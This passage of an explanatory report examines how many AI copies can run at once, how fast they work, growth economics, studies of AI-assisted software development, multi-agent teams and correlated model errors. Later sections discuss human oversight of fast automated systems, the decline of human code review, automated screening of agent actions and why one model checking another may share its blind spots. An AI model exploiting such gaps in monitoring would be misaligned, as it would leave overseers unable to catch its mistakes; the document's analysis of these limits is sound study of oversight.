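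Li and Bye's range supports him as far as it goes, since the same chips support billions of agents on cheap models but at most 171 million on the best ones. But the extra cost of the best performance has not lasted long. Epoch's researchers found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five tests in maths, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate a thousandfold cost gap would close in less than three years. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, projects that the cost of running models will fall tenfold a year, leaving enough computing for 1 per cent of knowledge workers in 2025, 10 per cent in 2026 and all of them in 2027. His projection applies to a fixed standard of work, however, and customers who move to each new, more expensive model don't get the whole saving.

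Ord's argument is also weaker against Epoch's 7 million than against Karnofsky's figure, because the token counts for the METR tasks already include those GPT-5 uses for reasoning and failed attempts. At 10 dollars per million tokens, an hour's debugging costs 1 to 10 dollars, while a software engineer might earn 50 to 100 dollars for it. Ord himself noted that a developer could get around the problem by distilling a slow, expensive system into a cheaper one inside its own labs, so that the heavy computing happens only once. It is still unclear how well that works for the hardest tasks, so a period of scarcity after the launch of a new system seems likely, but its length is hard to predict.

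### Chips, power and money

Companies also face limits on how many chips they can get. AI chips require high-bandwidth memory and the specialised packaging that joins it to the processor. The four largest designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppliers therefore can't get much more by diverting either from phones or laptops, and have to build new factories.

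Electricity looks like a looser limit for now. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100 equivalents is about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 480,000 in Epoch's October estimate would draw about 520 megawatts, or about 75 watts for each of 7 million digital workers, although Epoch's interval gives a range of 2 to 1,300 watts per worker. At 75 watts, a hundred million workers would need 7.5 gigawatts. Dean expects the leading company alone to draw about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, which he puts at 0.8 per cent of American generating capacity.

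Money may be the hardest limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in each of the past two years, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If a 20 per cent share grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that, the two companies could keep quadrupling only if the world's total did too, which would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. Epoch concludes that this is feasible only if AI itself speeds up the economy a great deal.

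After a slowdown of that sort, growth would still be fast compared with that of a human workforce. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth of 3 per cent a year would be unusually fast for a national workforce.

Companies also need their chips for other work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the common assumption that a company would train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies of it on the same machines. It also expects cloud companies to use most of their new chips to serve customers. Dean's forecast supports part of the objection, since it has the leading company devote 35 per cent of its computing to experiments and only 6 per cent to the AI researchers who design them.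 He thinks more researchers than that would have too little computing left to test their ideas. A company could run the much larger number that the formula allows only if it stopped training and experimenting.

### What the headcount leaves out

Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million, but few compared with the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about five billion. Denain and colleagues say that 7 million would not be enough to bring about explosive economic growth even if AI could fully replace a human worker. The number could grow, however. If digital workers multiplied 3.3-fold a year along with the chips, 7 million would become five billion in about five and a half years, though limits on spending make it doubtful that the growth would last that long. The workers could also be concentrated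 in AI research. Denain and colleagues count roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies, not all of them researchers, so even a small fraction of 7 million would outnumber them. Whether research would speed up in proportion depends on how well the copies can divide the work.

The objection that a headcount covers only tasks AI can do is more serious, because more hardware does not solve it. If a model cannot negotiate a lease, a million copies of it cannot either. As Denain and colleagues acknowledge, seven million digital workers are therefore not equivalent to seven million people in jobs. Nearly every job mixes tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly or not at all, so a firm can use digital labour only where its people can hand over a piece of work and take back the result. Denain and colleagues reply that the number will mean more as the range of tasks widens. In that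 case, they regard it as a lower bound on AI's economic effect, since AI will also do some things that no person can.

Usage data give some idea of how much work people have handed over to agents. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1 per cent of daily users of its coding agent, Codex, inside the company regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running several agents at once. Sixty hours is equivalent to two and a half copies running round the clock for one person. These users work at a leading AI company and have every reason to use the product, so the ratio is probably near the highest anyone managed at the time. It is still far below the thousand new engineers who start work in an afternoon.

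### Labour that a firm can buy

Economists have a more general reason to care how many copies can run. In the standard account of growth, output depends on capital K, which covers machines and buildings, on labour L, and on the state of technology A:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is roughly a third in most rich countries. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 2^(1/3), or about 26 per cent, because each worker has more machines than they can use well. If it doubles both, output doubles. A country can save part of its income and buy more machines, but it can't buy more people, so growth from saving alone gradually stops.

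In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson removed that restriction by letting computers do jobs as well as help people do them, so that firms can buy some of their labour as hardware. Saving then adds to L as well as K, and the shortage of workers no longer holds growth back. Suppose each dollar of machines and computers yields 50 cents of output a year and the country reinvests 40 per cent of it. Investment adds 20 per cent to the stock each year and wear removes 10 per cent, so the stock can keep growing by 10 per cent a year. Hanson found that growth could speed up by a factor of ten or more, and that wages could rise while computers mostly helped people, then fall as fast as the price of computers once computers could replace them.

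Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took the argument further in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In Romer's terms, labour bought as hardware is one more rival input that can be increased through saving. If some of the extra labour goes into research, the nonrival designs improve too, so doubling the rival inputs more than doubles output. A similar loop existed for much of history, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas about growing food. It ended when richer families began to have fewer children. An AI workforce could restore it, because extra income would again buy extra labour. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

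The argument depends on AI being able to replace labour broadly. If a tenth of the work in an economy still needs people, and the rest is useless without it, output can rise at most tenfold once everyone has moved to that tenth, and buying more chips after that adds nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu's result applies to AI that substitutes widely for labour, and they list the pace of automation as an open question. Land, ore and sites for power stations are also limited, so doubling the digital workforce does not double every input. Governments might restrict the technology too. How much each obstacle matters depends on how easily firms can work around it, and the evidence so far comes from machines that replaced only parts of jobs.

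The present growth in chips is not yet the loop that Hanson described. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks made up 1.4 per cent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share of 0.7 per cent. The rising share means that money moved into chips from other uses. Such a shift can multiply the digital workforce several times over without the economy growing any faster, but it must end once chips take all the investment that savers will give them. For labour to grow as capital does, digital workers must earn enough to pay for their successors. There are signs of this at individual firms. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from 9 to 30 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, and it has used that income, along with investors' money, to rent more chips. However, its customers mostly pay for help with work that people still direct,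 so further revenue growth depends on how much more of that work they can hand over.

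## How fast AI systems work

The number of running copies is a poor guide to how quickly each one works. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that its estimate of digital workers ignores this distinction. "Speed" can mean how fast signals move through the hardware, how many tokens a second a copy produces, or how long a copy takes to finish a task. AI's lead over people is smaller on each successive measure. By Bostrom's comparison, a microprocessor is ten million times as fast as a neuron. Measured in tokens a second, a large model on ordinary data-centre chips is something like ten or twenty times as fast as human thought. On a programming task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 might finish in a quarter of the time or take nearly three times as long.

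### From clock speed to tokens

Epoch puts human thought at about 8 tokens a second, a rate at which a neuron can fire no more than about 25 times per token. Erdil (2025) calculates in *Inference economics of language models* that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, can produce at most 215 tokens a second on H100 chips. For a chip running at two billion cycles a second, that is more than nine million cycles per token. These extra steps cancel nearly all of the chip's speed advantage, leaving the model about 26 times faster than human thought.

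A chip spends many of those cycles waiting, because it has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and an H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second. One pass through the weights takes 21 thousandths of a second, which allows 47 tokens a second.

An operator can split the weights among several chips so that each has less to read. The chips must then combine their results four times in each of the model's 80 layers, and each exchange takes about 11 millionths of a second before any data moves. The 320 exchanges add up to 3.5 thousandths of a second per token, which limits this method to about 290 tokens a second, however many chips the operator uses. Erdil's full calculation gives a practical maximum of 150 to 190 tokens a second on 24 chips, only three or four times the speed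 of one chip.

Data on the chip maker Groq support this account. Its chips read memory about 24 times faster than Nvidia's H100, but Erdil found that they usually ran models only two to three times faster than the best Nvidia-based services. He also found that quadrupling the number of weights in a conventional model roughly halves its speed, and that each new generation of Nvidia chips had raised speed by only about 25 per cent at a given cost per token. The number of copies the world can run has grown much faster than the speed of each copy.

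Engineers have found ways around part of the limit. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Erdil estimates that this can double the speed at the same cost if the large model accepts four fifths of the drafts. Engineers also use chips with very fast built-in memory. Dean lists a Cerebras chip that reads memory 5,800 times faster than an H100 but holds only 44 gigabytes and costs 2 to 3 million dollars. Mistral Large 4 would need at least 24 of these chips to hold its weights, at a cost of roughly 50 to 70 million dollars. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model that runs on Cerebras chips, and said it produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. That is about 120 times the speed of human thought.

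Forecasts of AI speed need some care, because writers measure human thought differently. Dean counts 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, but by Epoch's figure it is nearly 80 times. Amodei repeats his range of 10 to 100 times human speed in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but later in the essay he imagines AI systems working "hundreds of times faster" than people. Current large models are near the low end of his range. He also says the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit how fast a powerful AI can work.

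### Speed or numbers

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. In the Llama example, an H100 takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one copy's next token. If it runs a single copy, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Operators therefore process many copies' tokens together (batching), so that the chip reads the weights only once for all of them. The arithmetic for up to about 300 copies takes no longer than the reading, so each copy still gets 47 tokens a second. Each copy beyond that slows the others down.

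If an H100 chip rents for two dollars an hour, as Erdil assumes, a million tokens would cost about $11.80 with one copy on the chip and 4 cents with 300. Real savings are smaller, because the chip must also store and read each copy's text. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, and says the cost falls fastest below about five requests.

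Running an AI system at maximum speed greatly reduces the number of copies that the same chips can run. In Erdil's model, the best value for customers comes from running 247 copies of DeepSeek-V3 on 54 H100s, at 116 tokens a second each and 1.10 dollars per million tokens. To reach 215 tokens a second, a single copy needs 14 chips to itself, so the same 54 chips could run only three copies. A million tokens would then cost about 36 dollars, more than 30 times as much for less than double the speed.

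Dean's forecast for 2027 has the same trade-off on a larger scale. A thousand of the chips he expects could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The fast copies would produce about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. He guesses that a company would choose something in between at first, then favour speed as extra copies became less useful.

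Developers already charge more for faster output. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it advertised 2.5 times the usual speed at six times the price, or 150 dollars instead of 25 per million tokens written. To match market prices and speeds, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to customers rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. That is plausible for someone waiting at a screen, but much less so for an agent that works overnight.

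Any estimate of how many copies can run at once therefore assumes a speed for each copy. An estimate can't combine the largest number of copies from one calculation with the highest speed from another, because running more copies and running each one faster use the same chips.

### From tokens to finished work

A person thinks at about 30,000 tokens an hour, so a model writing 100 tokens a second is about 12 times faster. But on a programming task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens, between 3 and 33 times as many as the person. At 100 tokens a second, this takes between 17 minutes and nearly 3 hours, so the model can take longer than the person. At the 1,000 tokens a second of Codex-Spark, the same task would take between 2 and 17 minutes, if that smaller model could do it with as few tokens.

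These times cover only the production of tokens. An agent that changes a program must also wait for the computer to build and test it, and often for a person to answer a question or approve the result. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to extra processors, so this waiting limits how much faster the whole job can run. If 90 per cent of a job runs 100 times faster, the whole job runs about 9 times faster. If that 90 per cent runs only 12 times faster, the whole job runs nearly 6 times faster. Going from 12 to 100 therefore shortens the job by only a little over a third. Once a model is fairly fast, its owner gains more by reducing the waiting than by speeding up the model.

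### Two studies of software development

Software development is a good place to look for this effect because programmers use AI heavily and their tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

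A study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

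The company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI, with unlimited use of AI tools and many new projects. In programs begun before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only about 12 per cent, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

Reviewing became the slow part. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84 per cent. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against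 a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to software that users could install. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the later period probably used it privately.

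Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent. Lines of code rose to about 17 times their previous number. The gains were smaller at later stages, with projects per developer rising by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

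Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to AI's output and human effort being poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. In the kind of formula they use, if the two start out equally important, doubling the AI's output raises the combined result by about 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent. This limit is stricter than the one Amdahl's law gives when 90 per cent of the work is sped up, because here half the weight is on a human part that stays the same.

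Neither study randomly assigned developers to use AI, and keen developers may adopt new tools just when they are about to work harder. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying their method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found no lasting effect. They found a 23 per cent effect for Docker, a non-AI programming tool that may itself help developers. The effect of interactive AI agents alone was 109 per cent, so enthusiasm probably explains only a small part of that effect.

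The two studies differ on why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that gains rose as each developer used AI more, but could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks and found that the gains stayed level for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that better models matter more than practice. If they are right, further gains may come quickly, but only in the stages that models can do. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that companies' workflows date from before AI, and he recommended smaller teams and more staff on merging, releasing and maintaining software. Those changes would speed up the work people do, which neither group of researchers expects faster models alone to do.

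### A job with little waiting

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, arranging the job so that the AI hardly had to wait. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

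The rewrite took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*, an article reposted on a forum. The article also quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year. Nobody can check that estimate, but if it is right, the AI did the job about 33 times faster than the team would have.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups of 16, and barred them from running slow commands, including the tool that builds Rust programs. They rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, and each set of changes got two automated reviews. Nothing compiled at first, so Claude spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors.

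The copies could work this way because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Bun also had tests with a million checks, which did not depend on the programming language. The copies therefore did not need a person to tell them whether each piece was right. Most software projects have neither advantage, because their developers are still deciding what the program should do.

Even in this case, writing the code took only about two of the 11 days, so the job would still have taken about nine if Claude had written it instantly. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of the time watching the copies work, reading their output for mistakes and changing their instructions. Assuming ten tokens a line, each copy processed about one token of the old program every two seconds, far slower than models produce text. The copies used most of their time and tokens on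 reading, reasoning and checking.

### Machines that act before people can judge

The slow human stages that reduce AI's benefits also give people a chance to catch mistakes. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warns that machines can remove this chance. He grants that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given enough time. But the machine may finish before they understand what it is doing, so their criticism comes too late. He compares them to a driver who sees a wall but cannot react before the car hits it. If people cannot interrupt a fast machine whose actions are irreversible, he concludes, they must be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

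Stock markets provide a test of this argument, because trading programs have acted faster than people for decades. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. According to the American market regulators' joint report, the program matched its selling to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other programs began trading the same contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and some individual shares briefly traded for a penny.

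Nobody worked out what was happening in time to stop it. The fall in the futures ended when the exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices recovered. Wiener was right that people could not correct the programs as they ran, but the exchange's staff had decided in advance what a dangerous price movement looked like and had built a system fast enough to respond to it. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards, so some of the actions were reversible.

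On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began using new software that a technician had failed to install on one of eight servers. That server ran old, disused code and sent out millions of unintended orders. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes, or roughly 10 million a minute. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff had received 97 automated emails before the market opened that mentioned an error, but did not act on them. During the trading, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

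Knight's staff had 45 minutes, plenty of time to switch off a computer, but they did not know which one was at fault, and the firm had no automatic limit that would have stopped the orders. The case supports Wiener's point about understanding more than his image of the driver, whose problem is reaction time.

Both cases involved simple programs, so machines that act faster than people can judge are older than today's AI. The programs also did a narrow job, in which a falling price or a growing loss can trigger a halt. A trigger is harder to choose for an agent that writes software or answers customers' letters, because no single number shows that its work has gone wrong. Bun's million checks came close to providing one, but someone had to write them first.

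In most software development, a change can also wait until somebody has read it, so people have the time that Wiener feared they would lack, but many choose not to use it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among the developers the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

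## What many copies can do together

A firm can also run many copies of a model side by side to try to get more done. The copies have some advantages over human workers. They all have the same skills, and the firm doesn't have to recruit or train them. One copy can also take over another's whole record of a project, while a person taking over a project usually has to rely on a few meetings and her predecessor's notes.

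In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company staffed entirely by AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. Google could run a million copies of its best engineers, or copy a whole team that had worked well together and put it on a thousand projects. Copies of the chief executive could replace its 30,000 middle managers, and none of them would have interests of its own to pursue at the firm's expense. Patel is writing about future systems, and he is only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

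### Pooled learning

Patel also expects a central AI to send out specialised copies and absorb what each of them learns. Developers already do something like this when they train a model. Suppose n copies start with the same weights w, and each works through a hundred examples that no other copy sees. Copy i then computes a list g_i, which shows how a small change in each weight would change its errors. The training program averages the lists and adjusts every copy in the same way:

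w′ = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. All the copies finish the round with identical weights. With a thousand copies, these are the weights one copy would have reached by working through all 100,000 examples before adjusting. Hinton's argument that digital systems acquire knowledge better than brains depends largely on this step, because two people cannot combine their brains this way.

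A thousand copies learn less than a thousand times as fast as one, because beyond some point averaging over more copies hardly improves the direction of the adjustment. The copies also have to exchange their lists of adjustments often. If they train separately for too long, their weights drift apart, and averaging those weights may produce a model worse than any of the copies. For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, each list has about a trillion entries, so the copies have to sit in data centres with very fast connections.

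Once training ends and people start using the model, its weights no longer change, so the copies stop pooling what they learn. The developer can collect records of conversations and train the next version on them. Patel gives the example of Tesla, whose driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. But this learning arrives in batches, weeks or months late, and only from records the developer is allowed to use, which excludes those of many business customers. In the meantime, a copy can pass on a discovery only by writing it down where other copies will read it.

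Patel thinks future copies will exchange their internal numerical states instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He adds that words might still be better, because being brief forces the sender to work out what matters. Today's agents mostly exchange text, which each recipient has to process. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, several agents working together typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task, because they all read the same background, send each other messages and summarise results for the next agent.

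The economist Ronald Coase explained the size of firms by comparing the cost of organising work inside them with the cost of buying it outside. Patel also uses this argument to predict that AI firms will grow much larger than human ones, because copies will communicate with almost no overhead. But for now, communicating with other copies can take more resources than doing the work.

### Duplicated effort

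In 1995, the economist Charles Jones included duplicated effort in a model of how research leads to economic growth:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers more often pursue the same idea and only one of them adds anything, which economists call "stepping on toes". A laboratory that uses copies to multiply its researchers a hundredfold gets 100 times as many ideas a year if λ is 1, about 32 times as many if λ is 0.75, and 10 times as many if λ is 0.5. Economists have no precise estimate of λ for people, and it could be quite different for copies of a model.

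Many copies might cover less ground than the same number of people, because copies with the same weights and similar instructions tend to choose the same things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started on a shared programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their line of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When agents in another group were each asked to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. If 30 people chose at random among 30 equally promising research topics, they would cover about 19 of them, but if 18 of the 30 chose the same topic, the group could cover 13 at most.

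But λ might also be higher for copies, because an operator can assign them topics and no copy will insist on its own favourite. This works as long as somebody can list the tasks. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports an experiment from February 2026 that went well until the list ran out. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can carry out. No copy was in charge. Each one claimed a task by saving a text file in a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the system made the second pick another.

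At first, the 16 agents building a compiler had hundreds of failing tests, and each agent could work on a different one. Then they tried to compile the Linux operating system, which was a single enormous job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so the 16 achieved no more than one would have. Carlini then wrote a test that split the Linux files at random, compiling most of them with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. This let each agent look for faults in a different set of files.

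After two weeks, the agents had written a compiler of 100,000 lines at a cost of just under 20,000 dollars. It could build a working Linux for three types of processor and passed 99 per cent of most test suites. The agents had read 2 billion tokens and written 140 million. Assuming ten tokens a line, less than 1 per cent of the tokens they wrote ended up in the program. The compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. In a review quoted by Willison, Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, called it "a competent textbook implementation" of the sort a strong undergraduate team might manage. Carlini could not get much further, because new features kept breaking old ones.

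### Agents in teams

Several companies already sell products in which copies work together. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a Research feature in which one agent plans the work and starts others, which search for information at the same time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives another example, Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on one task.

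*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team to find out when teams help, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, the agents debated, took instructions from a coordinating agent, or did both. Each team had the same total budget of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

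Teams of agents did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent, because its members could research different aspects of a question at once. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the rate fell from 57 to 17 per cent for agents working separately. In one of these tasks, a single agent crafted a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, and it used much of its budget on messages. The differences were smaller on the other tasks, where teams that debated did 9 per cent better than a single agent at finding information on the web, and all the teams did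 2 to 15 per cent worse at repairing software.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, against 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of how much extra work the teams' coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. A firm that starts more copies usually pays for more computing as well, so the experiment's fixed budget put teams at a disadvantage. The study also used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks in each of the two software tests.

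Anthropic gave its agents a larger budget in an experiment on finding security flaws in 15 open-source programs. A group of 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview, each on its own virtual machine, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Copies that worked alone, each on a section of code that the researchers chose, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside those sections. Excluding those flaws, the group found about 5 per million tokens and the lone copies about 3, which Anthropic calls comparable. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, which is a reason to use both when the goal is to find as many as possible.

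Agents have more trouble building something together when each depends on the others' work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Groups of 80 agents submitted 876 sets of changes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but most never made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by not touching each other's files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Telling the agents which roles to fill, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

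Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM in the 1960s, gave one reason why large groups struggle in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, or 28 pairs for 8 people and 3,160 for 80. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in groups of agents that develop applications. Tokens per agent fell until a group had about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work.

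Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether copies tell each other what they know. The researchers gave four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and together these favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. People make the same mistake in such experiments. An operator with copies can remedy this by giving one copy the full record of every agent and letting it decide, as long as the record fits within the amount of text that the model can accept.

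These groups are small compared with the number of agents now working inside AI companies. Soni reports for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. It is unclear how many of them worked together on the same project. AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the company's research work, but Anthropic says none of the work it measured was done fully autonomously by AI.

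Anthropic also says that it screens every action before an agent carries it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one every 80 seconds for each agent, and the screening blocked about one in 47,000. A person who checked one decision a second for eight hours a day would need about 95 years to finish. So most of the checking must be automatic, and if another model does it, that model may miss the same things the agents miss.

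### Shared errors

Asking a thousand copies the same question is much less useful than asking a thousand independent experts. Suppose n copies estimate some quantity, and each estimate has a variance of σ², which measures how far estimates typically are from the truth. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average estimate is then

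(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent estimates, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. So n correlated estimates are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth 1,000/200.8, or about 5 independent judges. Ten copies are already worth 3.6, and no number of copies can be worth more than 1/r, which is 5. Survey statisticians use the same formula to work out how much less they learn from interviewing several people in one neighbourhood, who tend to give similar answers.

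The formula applies to judging and checking, and it doesn't limit work that can be split into independent parts. A thousand copies can translate a thousand different letters, even if they all make similar mistakes. But if the model misunderstands a legal term, it will probably do so in every letter that contains it.

Some of a copy's errors come from the random choice of tokens, and averaging removes these. Others come from the weights, which all the copies share, so the correlation between copies depends on the question. Even models from different companies have many errors in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they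 had picked at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no stated connection between the two models. So a firm that uses another company's model to check its own may get a less independent opinion than it expects.

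The same researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, a thousand judges give only about as much information as one and a half independent judges. This estimate is probably too low, because the researchers counted every difference from their own ratings as an error. If they rated a résumé too harshly, all the models would seem to make the same mistake.

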